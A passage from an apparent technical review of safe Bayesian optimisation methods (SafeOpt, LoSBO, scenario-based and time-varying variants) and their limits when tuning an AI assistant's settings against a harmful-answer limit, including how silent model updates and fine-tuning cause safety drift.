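Fiedler and colleagues first tested the bounds without an optimiser. They generated 100 random functions of one setting, each with an RKHS norm of 10, and simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings for each function. They then fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set and checked whether the whole function lay within two standard deviations of the prediction. The bounds failed in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function. Across functions, the standard deviation of this count was 3,882, close to the largest possible for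 that average (about 4,450). For most functions, then, the bounds must have either held in nearly all data sets or failed in nearly all of them. A user with one system cannot know which group it belongs to.

A failed bound causes an unsafe trial only if the optimiser relies on it near the safety limit. To measure that risk, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10. They gave it a slope limit slightly above the function's true maximum slope. They also ran it with a valid formula for $\beta_t$ and $\delta = 1\%$, entering the norm correctly, too low or too high:

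| Choice of $\beta_t$ | Runs with an unsafe trial, average function | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| Formula, norm entered as 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| Formula, correct norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| Formula, norm entered as 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |

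(Final performance is how far the recommended configuration gets from the safety limit to the best possible value.)

On the worst function, the constant of 2 led to an unsafe trial in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With the norm entered as 2.5, 1,338 runs had one, compared with the 100 the theorem would allow. The average for that row, 0.86%, is below the 1% target, but SafeOpt's guarantee is supposed to hold for whichever function the user has, including the worst one.

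With the correct norm, the runs had no unsafe trials, which is safer than the theorem guarantees. However, using this norm also prevented nearly a third of the runs from starting.

### A multiplier that users can compute

One reason for the rule of thumb is that the usual formula for $\beta_t$ contains the maximum information gain, which is hard to calculate. The version that Fiedler and colleagues use instead, which needs only the trials actually run, follows from Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis. In the notation used so far, it is

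$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{s}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\left(\mathbf{I}+\frac{1}{s^2}\mathbf{K}\right)+2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

where $s^2$ and $\mathbf{K}$ are the noise variance and the kernel matrix of the Gaussian process. (One equation in the preprint counts the logarithm of the determinant twice. The form above agrees with the lines that follow that equation and with a footnote in the published article.)

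The determinant is small when the trials are close together and large when they are spread over unrelated configurations. With the values used earlier for the assistant, $\beta$ is 5.4 after 30 trials of a single configuration and 10.7 after one trial each of 30 unrelated configurations. The usual formula gives about 10.8 in both cases because it has to allow for the second.

This makes a valid $\beta_t$ easy to calculate once the user enters $B$. In the simulations, the norm of 10 alone made $\beta_t$ more than five times as large as the rule-of-thumb value, which explains why so many runs never started.

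### Why nobody can supply the norm

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a summary for control engineers, states that there is currently no way to derive an upper bound on the norm from typical engineering knowledge. Mathematicians have several exact descriptions of the norm, but none of them can be used to calculate a value from that knowledge.

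The function's exact safety values at a finite set of configurations give a lower bound on its norm. If the vector $\mathbf{g}$ holds those values and $\mathbf{K}$ is the kernel matrix for the configurations, the norm is at least $\sqrt{\mathbf{g}^\top\mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{g}}$. Suppose the company knew that one configuration of the assistant has a harmful-answer rate of 1% and that a close neighbour, with a prior correlation of 0.8, has a rate of 6%. The safety values are then +4 and −1 points, and the norm is at least 2.7, which would disprove the company's assumption of $B=2$. No finite set of values could confirm an assumed bound, because the function could have a narrow spike between the tested configurations. Real readings are also noisy, so the company doesn't have the exact values the formula needs.

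For many common kernels, the norm can also be described by breaking the function into waves of different frequencies and penalising the high ones. This explains why a rough function has a large norm, but people don't usually describe the behaviour of a robot or a language model in those terms. Most other kernel methods don't have this problem. A support vector machine, for example, can be trained without knowing the norm of the target function.

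The norm also depends on the kernel, so an error in the kernel can invalidate an otherwise correct bound. If the lengthscale is too long, the true function has a larger norm or may lie outside the set of functions the theorem covers. When Fiedler and colleagues made the lengthscale four times too long, SafeOpt again ran unsafe trials, even with the formula for $\beta_t$. In practice, users estimate the lengthscale during the search, which the theorem doesn't allow for.

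If a user enters a very large norm $B$ to be safe, SafeOpt may be unable to add any neighbours to the starting configurations, because a larger $B$ reduces the lower confidence bound at every configuration, including those. In the earlier example, eight trials with an average harmful-answer rate of 1% raised the lower bound to 2 points. If the company changes $B$ from 2 to 10 and nothing else in the model, it needs 46 trials instead of eight, which exceeds its budget of 30. $B=10$ is not an extreme assumption, since it still implies that no configuration has a harmful-answer rate above 35%. The company could reduce $B$ by giving the model a larger prior standard deviation, but it would still have to know how rough the function is relative to the new prior.

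### Safety from a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues respond to this by removing the Gaussian process from the safety decision. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), needs the slope limit $L_x$ that SafeOpt already uses, plus a number $E$ that the measurement error never exceeds. After a trial of $x$ with the reading $z$, it adds a configuration $x'$ to the safe set if

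$$z - E - L_x\,d(x,x') \ge 0.$$

The proof follows SafeOpt's, using $z-E$ as the lower bound on the true safety value at $x$. If $L_x$ and $E$ are correct, every trial is certain to be feasible.

LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which member of the safe set to test. A poor kernel or a bad $\beta$ can waste trials but can't cause an unsafe one, so the user can adjust both during the search. In the simulations above, LoSBO with $\beta=2$ had no unsafe trials, and only 0.018% of runs never started. Its final performance was 90.9%, compared with 82.5% for SafeOpt with the correct norm. Fiedler and colleagues attribute the better performance to the optimistic $\beta$, which SafeOpt can't use without risking safety.

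These results show how LoSBO performs when its inputs are right. The simulations took $L_x$ from the true function and added 10%, and they set $E$ to twice the largest possible error. The doubling is meant to prevent false alarms, because a barely feasible configuration can give a reading below zero, which might trigger an emergency stop on a real machine.

There is no proof that LoSBO will find a good configuration. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly in some cases, though they didn't see one in their experiments. LoSBO never averages readings when it extends the safe set, so if the company tests a configuration ten times, only the highest reading counts. This is valid when $E$ is a hard limit, but it loses the main benefit of repeating a test.

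A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid that makes SafeOpt and LoSBO impractical beyond about three settings. LoSBO's safe set is a collection of balls around tested configurations, so an ordinary optimisation routine can search each ball for the best candidate. With one setting, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than SafeOpt with the correct norm. On problems with two, six and ten settings, Fiedler and colleagues compared it only with random search.

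### Simulating the noise

SafeOpt's theorem also assumes that one sub-Gaussian limit $R$ covers the noise at all configurations. Some sensors break this assumption by occasionally producing very large errors, and in other systems the noise depends on the settings. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) replaces $R$ with a bound computed from simulated noise. The user has to supply a noise distribution that a computer can sample from. In each round, the algorithm draws simulated errors from this distribution and uses the largest absolute error, $\bar\varepsilon_t$, as that round's noise bound.

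The number of draws depends on two probabilities, $\nu$ and $\kappa$. The real error may exceed the bound with probability at most $\nu$, and this must hold with confidence $1-\kappa$, because the draws could happen to be unusually small. For a single function with $\nu=10\%$ and $\kappa=0.1\%$, the algorithm needs 71 draws in round 1 and 135 in round 30, which takes almost no computing time.

The multiplier is then $B$ plus a term proportional to $\sqrt{\bar\varepsilon_1^2+\dots+\bar\varepsilon_t^2}$. That term covers the case where all the errors have the same sign, so repeated tests no longer average the noise away. Suppose the assistant's measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The allowance for noise stays near the size of the largest simulated error, about 2.7 points, however often the company tests one configuration. With the formula from Fiedler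 and colleagues, it falls to 0.6 points after 30 trials.

The theorem guarantees safety over the whole search with probability $1-\nu$, but the simulated bounds limit the risk to $\nu$ only within each round. With $\nu=10\%$, the chance that at least one of 30 independent errors exceeds its bound could be as high as 96%. A careful user would divide $\nu$ by the number of rounds and draw more samples.

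In one experiment, Tokmak and colleagues used heavy-tailed noise that grew with the setting. Their algorithm stayed safe but the standard one didn't, which isn't surprising because they had given the standard one $R = 0.00001$, far below the noise they added. They also tuned two controller settings of a simulated robot arm for 200 rounds without an unsafe trial. In all of these tests, the user still has to know the norm.

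### Simulating the function

A later method removes the norm as well. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, ask the user for a way to generate random functions that could plausibly be the true one. In their version, each function is a weighted sum of fixed shapes with random weights. In every round, the algorithm

1. draws a random function and a set of simulated measurement errors;
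2. changes the function's weights as little as possible so that the function plus the simulated errors matches the readings so far;
3. repeats this many times;
4. takes the lowest and highest values at each configuration as the confidence bounds;
5. puts a configuration in the safe set if its lower bound meets the limit.

The shapes can include sudden steps, so the method can represent a safety value that drops abruptly at some setting, which a smooth kernel can't do.

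For a grid of 1,000 configurations with $\nu=10\%$ and $\kappa=0.1\%$, the basic theorem requires 21,338 functions. In Tokmak and colleagues' example, only 41 of them touched the bounds anywhere. A refined procedure counts the functions that touch the bounds and adjusts the total accordingly. It stopped with 674 functions, after drawing 1,877 altogether, and gave tighter bounds over most of the grid.

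One test of the method used a real Furuta pendulum, in which a controller has to keep a swinging rod upright at the end of a rotating arm. Over 20 rounds of tuning two controller settings, no trial exceeded the angle limits, and the rod swung much less with the final controller than with the first. This was a single search, so it provides little evidence about how often the method fails.

The guarantee is that, with confidence $1-\kappa$, the next trial is feasible with probability at least $1-\nu$. This again applies to one round at a time, so for a total risk of 5% over 30 rounds, the company would have to set $\nu$ to about 0.17%. More importantly, the probability is an average over the functions that the user's generator produces, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds for each fixed function. The gap between the average and the worst function in the simulations by Fiedler and colleagues shows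 how much this can matter. If the generator rarely or never produces functions like the real one, even the average is of little use. Tokmak and colleagues say the guarantee depends on the choice of generator and leave the effect of a wrong choice to future work.

### What a company could supply for the harmful-answer rate

All four methods need a feasible starting configuration, and a filter that refuses every request provides one. They differ in what else the company has to know:

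| Method | Other knowledge required | Availability for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with a valid $\beta$ | Norm bound, slope limit, $R$ | Only $R$ is known |
| LoSBO | Slope limit, hard limit on the error | Slope limit partly measurable; no useful hard limit |
| Simulated noise | Norm bound, noise distribution | Noise distribution known; norm unknown |
| Simulated functions | Distribution of possible functions, noise distribution | Noise distribution known; functions only by analogy |

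The assumptions about noise are the easiest to meet. If the company draws fresh prompts at random and its judge is accurate, the number of harmful answers follows a binomial distribution, so methods for heavy-tailed noise offer little benefit. But if the judge misses 40% of harmful answers, none of these noise models will correct for it.

A distribution of possible functions is harder to find. The company could look at how the harmful-answer rate varied with the settings of its earlier assistants and assume that the new one behaves similarly. But it would probably have records for only a few assistants, so it would have to fit a distribution to those and draw hundreds of functions from it. The safety guarantee would then depend on the fit.

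LoSBO seems the closest to usable, although its hard limit on the error, $E$, doesn't suit counts, because even a configuration with a high harmful-answer rate could, with a tiny probability, give 400 harmless answers. The company could replace $E$ with a binomial confidence limit and accept a small probability of failure. If it allows a total risk of 5%, split equally over 30 rounds, it can certify a configuration as feasible only if at most seven of the 400 answers in its trial are harmful. If none are harmful, the upper confidence limit on the rate is 1.6%. With a slope limit of 10 points per unit of temperature, every temperature within 0.34 of the one tested is then safe to try.

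The company still has to find a value for the slope limit. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest using physical knowledge or detailed simulations for a machine, but no comparable physical law determines how fast harmful answers increase with temperature. The company could measure the slope in an isolated test, where unsafe trials do no damage. However, comparing two 400-prompt tests at temperatures 0.1 apart gives a slope with a standard error of about 15 points per unit, which is larger than the limit of 10. Reducing that error to 1 point per unit would take about 95,000 prompts at each temperature, and the slope could still be steeper at other temperatures.

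The filter is easier to handle, because the company can generate one batch of answers without it, record the filter's score for each, and use that batch to see how the harmful-answer rate changes at every threshold. System prompts have no natural distance between them, so a slope limit can't be used to judge whether a new prompt is safe, and the company would need a separate safe starting configuration for each prompt.

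If the slope limit for temperature is set at 10 points per unit but the true slope is 20, LoSBO would still include in the safe set a configuration 0.34 away from a perfect trial, even though that configuration could have a harmful-answer rate of 8.4%.

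## What goes wrong when the system changes between evaluations?

The methods so far treat the safety value of a configuration as a fixed number. For an assistant in use it varies with time, because the harmful-answer rate also depends on things that the optimiser doesn't set:

$$g_t(x) = 5\% - \Pr(\text{harmful answer} \mid x,\ \text{model}_t,\ \text{prompts}_t,\ \text{data and tools}_t).$$

Drift is any change in $g_t(x)$ while $x$ stays the same. An update to the judge can change the readings in a way that looks like drift, even if $g_t(x)$ hasn't changed.

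### What can change

| What changes | Example | What repeated tests on the old prompts show |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider retrains the model, or the company fine-tunes it | The change |
| Software around the model | A new system prompt or a stricter content filter | The change |
| Incoming prompts | Users start pasting in long documents | Nothing |
| Connected data and tools | The assistant can search a new set of documents | The change, if the tests use the live connections |
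| The judge | The judge's provider updates it | A change in the measured rate, though the true rate is the same |
| The system's own history | The company trains the assistant on each round's conversations | The change, mixed with the effect of the new configuration |

A change in the incoming prompts can put a configuration over the limit even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose 10% of requests are harmful and the assistant gives a harmful answer to 30% of those, for an overall rate of 3%. If the share of harmful requests doubles, the rate rises to 6%. A company that still draws its 400 test prompts from the old pool will still measure about 3%.

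A prompt's form, as well as its subject, can affect how often a model responds harmfully. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) lengthened the user-supplied harmful text to nearly the maximum input length, with almost no change in meaning. The harmful-response rate rose by up to 7.8 percentage points for Llama 2 and 21.1 for Llama 3. For most other models, including GPT-4 Turbo, it fell slightly.

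An update to the judge can make an infeasible configuration look feasible. Suppose the judge never raises false alarms and its catch rate falls from 90% to 60%. The expected reading for a configuration with a true rate of 7% then falls from 6.3% to 4.2%. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help if the company still uses the old catch rate, because it raises the 4.2% to only 4.7%.

If the company trains the assistant on each round's conversations, the search itself causes the drift. A trial at a high temperature then affects every later trial, and testing the same configurations in a different order would give different results. In *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2024), Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe report a mild physical version of this from tuning a small drone. The settings of one flight had some influence on the next, even with a pause in between.

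### How often hosted models change

A company that rents its model may not know when the model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address that customers call. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine providers that sell access to their own models. One of them, DeepSeek, used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in nineteen months.

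Some providers let customers request a fixed version, which partly solves the problem. Abraham and Bucknall found documentation for such versions at five of the nine providers, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. None gave outsiders a way to check that the system answering requests, including its filters and system prompt, was the one tested in the published safety evaluation.

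*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models served through APIs change. For more than four months, the researchers sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider). They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, from shifts in the probabilities of the first word of the answer. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but they observed those too briefly to rule out a true rate of 0.4 per year.

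At 0.86 changes a year, the chance of at least one change is about 7% during a search of 30 daily rounds and 58% during a year of use. The method deliberately ignores small shifts, so these figures may be too low. But a new graphics processor can count as a change without making the assistant any less safe. Chauvin and colleagues also mention three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on the social network X. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

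### How much safety changes between versions

A model's responses to harmful requests can change greatly between versions. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things, and the hosted Gemini models changed twice while the researchers were designing the test. In categories such as committing physical violence, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions. This change happened to make the model safer, which would have been lucky for a company that had tuned its filter on an earlier version.

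Other updates have gone the opposite way. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models and later to their successors. Half of the prompts included an image. People rated the answers, and an attack succeeded if the answer contained any harmful content:

| Older model | Newer model | Attack success, older | Attack success, newer |
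|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

(These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its results section gives much lower rates for the older GPT and Claude models, but the changes it reports between generations match the appendix.)

The newer GPT and Claude models refused fewer requests outright, which may explain part of the rise. Some of the rise may come from the raters, since 17 people rated the first set of answers and 12 rated the second. The newer models were openly announced successors, so the differences are probably larger than those from a typical silent update.

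For the GPT models, the whole increase came from prompts with images, where attack success rose from 9% to 27%. On text-only prompts, it fell from 30% to 26%. A company that tested only with text would have seen an improvement and missed the threefold increase on prompts with images.

Ordinary traffic is much less adversarial than these prompts. If one request in ten resembled them, and the rest never led to a harmful answer, a rise of 8 to 10 percentage points in attack success would add 0.8 to 1 point to the overall harmful-answer rate. That would still put a configuration at 4.5% over the 5% limit.

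A system's outcomes on individual requests can change even when its overall harmful-answer rate doesn't. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which two consecutive versions produce different outcomes, such as an answer and a refusal. If the outcomes are "harmful" and "harmless", the harmful-answer rate can't change by more than this share, but it can change by much less. Suppose 4% of requests go from harmless to harmful and another 4% go the other way. The rate stays the same, although 8% of requests have a different outcome. At another temperature or filter threshold, these changes may not cancel out, so a stable rate at one configuration is weak evidence that the rate is stable at others.

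### Fine-tuning on harmless data

A company can also cause a large change itself by fine-tuning the assistant on harmless examples from its own business. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that this can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and later work has mostly confirmed it.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment with five random seeds to see how much the results vary. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets, after removing anything related to safety. Each run made five passes over 14,624 examples. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests.

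The models fulfilled a substantially larger share of unsafe requests in every case. With further passes, that share kept rising or stayed at the higher level. A company that trains its assistant a little more after each round could therefore see its safety value fall throughout the search.

The outcome also depended on the random seed. In the most variable case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. The standard error at these rates is about 2 points, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Retraining with the same data and settings can therefore change the model's safety value.

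To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the human answers with Llama's own. Fine-tuning on those did much less damage, which suggests that most of the damage comes from new content rather than from fine-tuning itself. In *DataShield* (2026), a model's internal activations still separated harmful from harmless requests after harmless fine-tuning, but the model complied with the harmful ones more often. Checking that the assistant still recognises harmful requests would therefore miss this kind of drift.

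The size of fine-tuning's effect on safety, and sometimes even its direction, is hard to predict. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, the model became less harmful, probably because OpenAI adds safety measures to the process. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), one measure of unsafe answers was 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, 61.2% for a medical version called UltraMedical, and 4.8% for another medical version. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which used a different test, found that UltraMedical fine-tuning consistently improved safety, while three other medical model families became less safe. A company therefore can't predict the size of the change from knowing that its training data are medical and harmless.

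### Which step of the proof fails

SafeOpt's proof splits the prediction error into a part that would remain without noise and a part due to noise. With drift there is a third part, because the reading from round $i$ measures the old function $g_i$, not the present one, $g_t$. Let $\mathbf{g}_t$ contain the present safety values at the tested configurations. The error is then

$$\mu(x)-g_t(x) = \underbrace{\mathbf{w}(x)^\top\mathbf{g}_t-g_t(x)}_{\text{error without noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{w}(x)^\top\boldsymbol{\eta}}_{\text{effect of noise}} + \underbrace{\sum_i w_i(x)\,\big[g_i(x_i)-g_t(x_i)\big]}_{\text{effect of drift}}.$$

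Nothing in $\beta_t$ accounts for drift in the system. The norm bound $B$ still covers the error that would remain without noise, provided that the current function satisfies it, and the martingale inequality still covers the noise. The posterior standard deviation doesn't account for drift either, because it doesn't depend on the measured values and so keeps shrinking even when new results contradict old ones.

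Suppose the company tests one configuration in every round, and its harmful-answer rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a round, from 2.05% in round 1. The weights $w_i$ are then almost equal and add up to nearly 1, so the Gaussian process in effect pools all the readings. After $n$ rounds, the pooled rate is too low for the next round by

$$0.1 \times \frac{n+1}{2} \text{ points}, \qquad \text{with a standard error of} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{400\,n}},$$

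where $p$ is the average rate so far. The error grows with every round while the standard error shrinks:

| Rounds pooled | Expected pooled rate | Two standard errors (points) | True rate in the next round | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.25% | 0.66 | 2.55% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 2.50% | 0.49 | 3.05% | 0.55 |
| 20 | 3.00% | 0.38 | 4.05% | 1.05 |
| 30 | 3.50% | 0.34 | 5.05% | 1.55 |

After 20 rounds, the company has 8,000 graded answers and an interval from about 2.6% to 3.4%. The true rate in the next round is 4.05%, which is more than five standard errors from the estimate. After 30 rounds the interval is even narrower, and the configuration is about to become infeasible. With only five rounds of data, the interval would have contained the true rate.

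SafeOpt's bounds are wider than two standard errors, but this only delays the failure. With the earlier prior for the assistant, $B=2$ and $R=1$, the formula that uses the actual trials gives $\beta = 5.4$ and a margin of about 1 point after 30 rounds. The lower bound on the safety value is then about +0.5 points, so SafeOpt would class the configuration as safe, although the true safety value in round 31 is −0.05.

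Estimating the noise from the data doesn't fix this either. Over 20 rounds, the drift raises the standard deviation of the readings to about 1.03 points, from the 0.85 expected with 400 prompts. If the company used the larger value, two standard errors would be 0.46 points instead of 0.38, which is still less than half of the error.

An abrupt change causes a similar problem. Suppose the rate is 2% for 20 rounds, and a provider's update then raises it to 7%. If the company keeps testing this configuration and pools all the results, the pooled rate takes another 30 rounds to reach the 5% limit. A single new test of 400 prompts, taken alone, would give a rate above 5% more than nine times in ten. Including the old results is therefore worse than discarding them, because they outweigh the new results that would reveal the violation.

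### A safe set that never shrinks

With drift, SafeOpt's rule of keeping the tightest bound from any earlier round preserves the most optimistic result.

In the gradual example, the lower bound on the safety value peaks at about 0.9 points around round 14, then declines because the newer readings are worse. SafeOpt keeps the 0.9 as its lower bound. The configuration becomes infeasible in round 31 but stays in the safe set, and SafeOpt continues to use it, with the slope limit, to classify its neighbours as safe. If the readings match the true rates, the bounds don't contradict each other until around round 58, when the upper bound falls below the stored lower bound. By then the true rate is nearly 7.8%.

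The starting configurations have the same problem, because SafeOpt always treats them as safe. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues show this in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024), using a small artificial problem with two settings. The feasible configurations form a disc that moves away and comes back every 50 rounds. The formula for the disc implies that the starting configuration is infeasible in about 15 of every 50 rounds. The paper plots two of these infeasible rounds, 30 and 170, and in both, SafeOpt's safe set still included the starting configuration, along with others outside the disc.

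Recomputing the safe set in every round doesn't ensure safety if the bounds still come from old data. Holzapfel and colleagues tested a version of SafeOpt that does recompute it, with the common choice of $\beta = 2$. They let it tune the position controller of a simulated drone, then reduced the settings of a second controller, which keeps the drone level, to 65% of their original values. The drone crashed in all 50 runs when the algorithm kept exploring, but never crashed when the algorithm stopped exploring after 15 rounds and kept the best controller it had found.

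This is probably because the chosen controller was still safe after the change, but many others that the old data classed as safe were not. But stopping the search is not a reliable remedy. On a real drone, with a larger change, both versions crashed in two of ten runs.

### Why no data can prove the next trial safe

If the system can change in any way after the last measurement, no algorithm can explore and still provide the every-trial safety guarantee, even if it discards old data at the right moment.

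Suppose the company has finished round 20 and wants a guarantee for round 21. Compare two assistants that it might have:

- Assistant A doesn't change after round 20.
- Assistant B is identical to A up to and including round 20. An update then raises its harmful-answer rate above 5% at every configuration.

Any given set of readings up to round 20 is equally likely with either assistant. The algorithm chooses its next trial from these readings alone, so it must choose in the same way for both. With assistant B, every trial it could choose is infeasible. If the algorithm guarantees at most a 5% chance of an infeasible trial for either assistant, it can run round 21 with a probability of at most 5%, even if the company has assistant A.

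Even if the company tested a million prompts a round and knew the exact harmful-answer rate up to round 20, it still couldn't rule out assistant B. Testing immediately before each live trial leaves less time for the system to change, but it always leaves some. The same reasoning applies to the final-choice guarantee, because users receive the recommended configuration after the last test.

A fallback configuration that stays feasible whatever changes helps only a little by itself. One example is a filter that refuses every request, if the company controls the filter. Assistant B then becomes an assistant for which every other configuration is infeasible after round 20. The algorithm can safely run the fallback, but it still can't try anything else with a probability of more than 5%, so the company is left with a safe assistant that refuses every request. Holzapfel and colleagues call the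 search for advance guarantees under arbitrary changes "an ill-posed problem".

The argument holds even if assistant B is far-fetched, as long as it is possible. A company might reasonably accept a small risk of such an update, but the risk has to be small compared with the promised 5% failure probability. At the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues measured, the chance of a change during 30 daily rounds was about 7%. Unless the company can argue that most updates leave its configurations feasible, that risk alone exceeds the 5% limit, even before accounting for measurement error.

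### Which assumptions restore a guarantee

One way out is to assume that the safety value changes slowly. Li and colleagues require a change bound $L(t)$ such that, for every configuration,

$$|g_{t+1}(x)-g_t(x)| \le L(t).$$

If the safety value is at least 0.5 points in round 20 and $L(20)$ is 0.1 points, the safety value is at least 0.4 points in round 21, which rules out assistant B. This assumption may suit gradual changes, such as a slow shift in what users ask, but it fits provider updates less well. The safety value can't exceed 5 points, because a harmful-answer rate can't be below zero. With a change bound above 5 points, no configuration is provably feasible in the next round. A bound that covered the Gemini update, at least for requests of that kind, would be ten times that limit.

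Holzapfel and colleagues allow abrupt changes but assume that they are rare. They need four conditions:

1. After each change, the system stays the same for some minimum time.
2. A known fallback controller is safe both before and after every change.
3. The algorithm detects every change that matters for performance.
4. The controller in use at the moment of a change doesn't make the system fail outright.

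The guarantee relies heavily on condition 4, which assumes away the worst case for the first trial after a change. The condition also weakens the guarantee. Holzapfel and colleagues distinguish the safety limit from a lower level at which the drone crashes, and a trial that coincides with a change only has to stay above the lower level. For the assistant, this would be like tolerating a harmful-answer rate of up to, say, 10% in the round of an update, so long as the company notices and switches to the refuse-everything filter. Condition 3 is also hard to meet when one test of 400 prompts has a standard error of about one percentage point, and Li and colleagues warn that such detection may miss changes.

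A company that can't justify either set of assumptions can aim for the weaker long-run guarantee. With $\alpha = 10\%$, it could use the fallback in 27 of 30 rounds and try new configurations in the other three. At most three trials would then be infeasible, however the assistant changes. This requires no Gaussian process, slope limit or change bound, but it does require the fallback, because without it assistant B would violate the limit in every round after the update. Users would get only refusals in 27 of the 30 rounds, so a useful method would have to use the fallback much less often and still limit the number of violations.

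## Does the guarantee survive if the speed of change is bounded?

A safety guarantee can still hold under drift if the company knows how far the safety value may move from one round to the next. Old readings then remain evidence about the current value, though weaker as they age. Researchers first worked out how to use ageing data without a safety limit, and Li and colleagues later added one in an algorithm called TVSafeOpt.

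### Forgetting old data

Time-varying Bayesian optimisation treats time as a further input to the Gaussian process. Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that the unknown function takes a small random step after every round:

$$f_{t+1}(x) = \sqrt{1-\omega}\,f_t(x) + \sqrt{\omega}\,h_{t+1}(x).$$

Here $h_{t+1}$ is a fresh random function from the same Gaussian process, and $\omega$, between 0 and 1, is the drift rate. The square roots keep the overall variance constant. This model is equivalent to multiplying the kernel by a factor for time:

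$$k\big((x,t),(x',t')\big) = k(x,x')\,(1-\omega)^{|t-t'|/2}.$$

The posterior formulas stay the same apart from the new kernel. A reading now loses weight as it ages, and the uncertainty about a configuration grows again if nobody tests it.

Suppose the company models the safety value this way with the earlier prior, a measurement error of 1 point and $\omega = 1\%$, which means a typical change of 0.3 points a round. Even if it tests one configuration every round, the standard deviation of its prediction for the next round never falls below about 0.59 points. Without forgetting, the standard deviation would fall to 0.18 points after 30 rounds. In the earlier example of gradual drift, forgetting cuts the error after 30 rounds from 1.55 points to about 0.4 and widens the interval from ±0.34 to ±1.2 points, so it contains the true value.

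Bogunovic and colleagues also tried discarding all data at regular intervals, which did worse than gradual forgetting on both artificial and real data but much better than never forgetting. *No-Regret Algorithms for Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2021) analyses a sliding window, which keeps only the last $w$ rounds. A longer window averages out more noise but includes more outdated readings. If the safety value can fall by up to 0.1 points a round, the company needs a margin of about 1.0 point to be 95% sure of the next round's value when it uses the last six or seven tests of one configuration, compared with 1.7 points when it uses only the latest test and 1.9 when it uses all 30.

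### Why these methods don't guarantee safety

The theory behind these methods concerns regret, the total loss from not running the best configuration. The best configuration now changes too, so regret is measured against the best one in each round.

If the function keeps changing at a constant rate, the average regret per round usually can't fall to zero. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that total regret grows at least in proportion to $T\omega$ for any algorithm. Bardou and Thiran (2025), in *Asymptotic Performance of Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, extend this to all the usual time kernels except those that describe fixed rhythms. They simulated two kinds of function that changed equally fast from one round to the next. The average regret fell to zero for the periodic kind and levelled off above zero for the other. An optimiser could therefore learn a weekly pattern in users' requests,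 but if the requests also have even a small unpredictable component, the average regret stays above zero.

Other results limit the total change over the whole search instead. *An Optimization-based Algorithm for Non-stationary Kernel Bandits without Prior Knowledge* (2022) defines this variation budget as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_x |f_{t+1}(x)-f_t(x)| \le V.$$

Cai and Scarlett (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Time-Varying Kernelized Bandits*, prove that every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. If the function changes at a steady speed, doubling the length of the search also doubles $V$, and so doubles this lower bound. The average regret per round can therefore approach zero only if the change gradually dies out.

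A variation budget is of little use for safety, because it doesn't limit when the change happens. A budget of 3 points over 30 rounds allows a fall of about 0.1 points in each round, but it also allows a single fall of 3 points in round 21.

The proofs also allow occasional errors that a safety proof can't. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) shows that, with forgetting, the multiplier $\beta$ can stay constant instead of growing with time. Its proof lets the confidence bounds fail in rare rounds and limits the average loss in those rounds. That works for regret, but a failed bound in a single round can expose users to an infeasible configuration. The every-trial guarantee therefore needs the bounds to hold in all rounds at once.

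### How TVSafeOpt works

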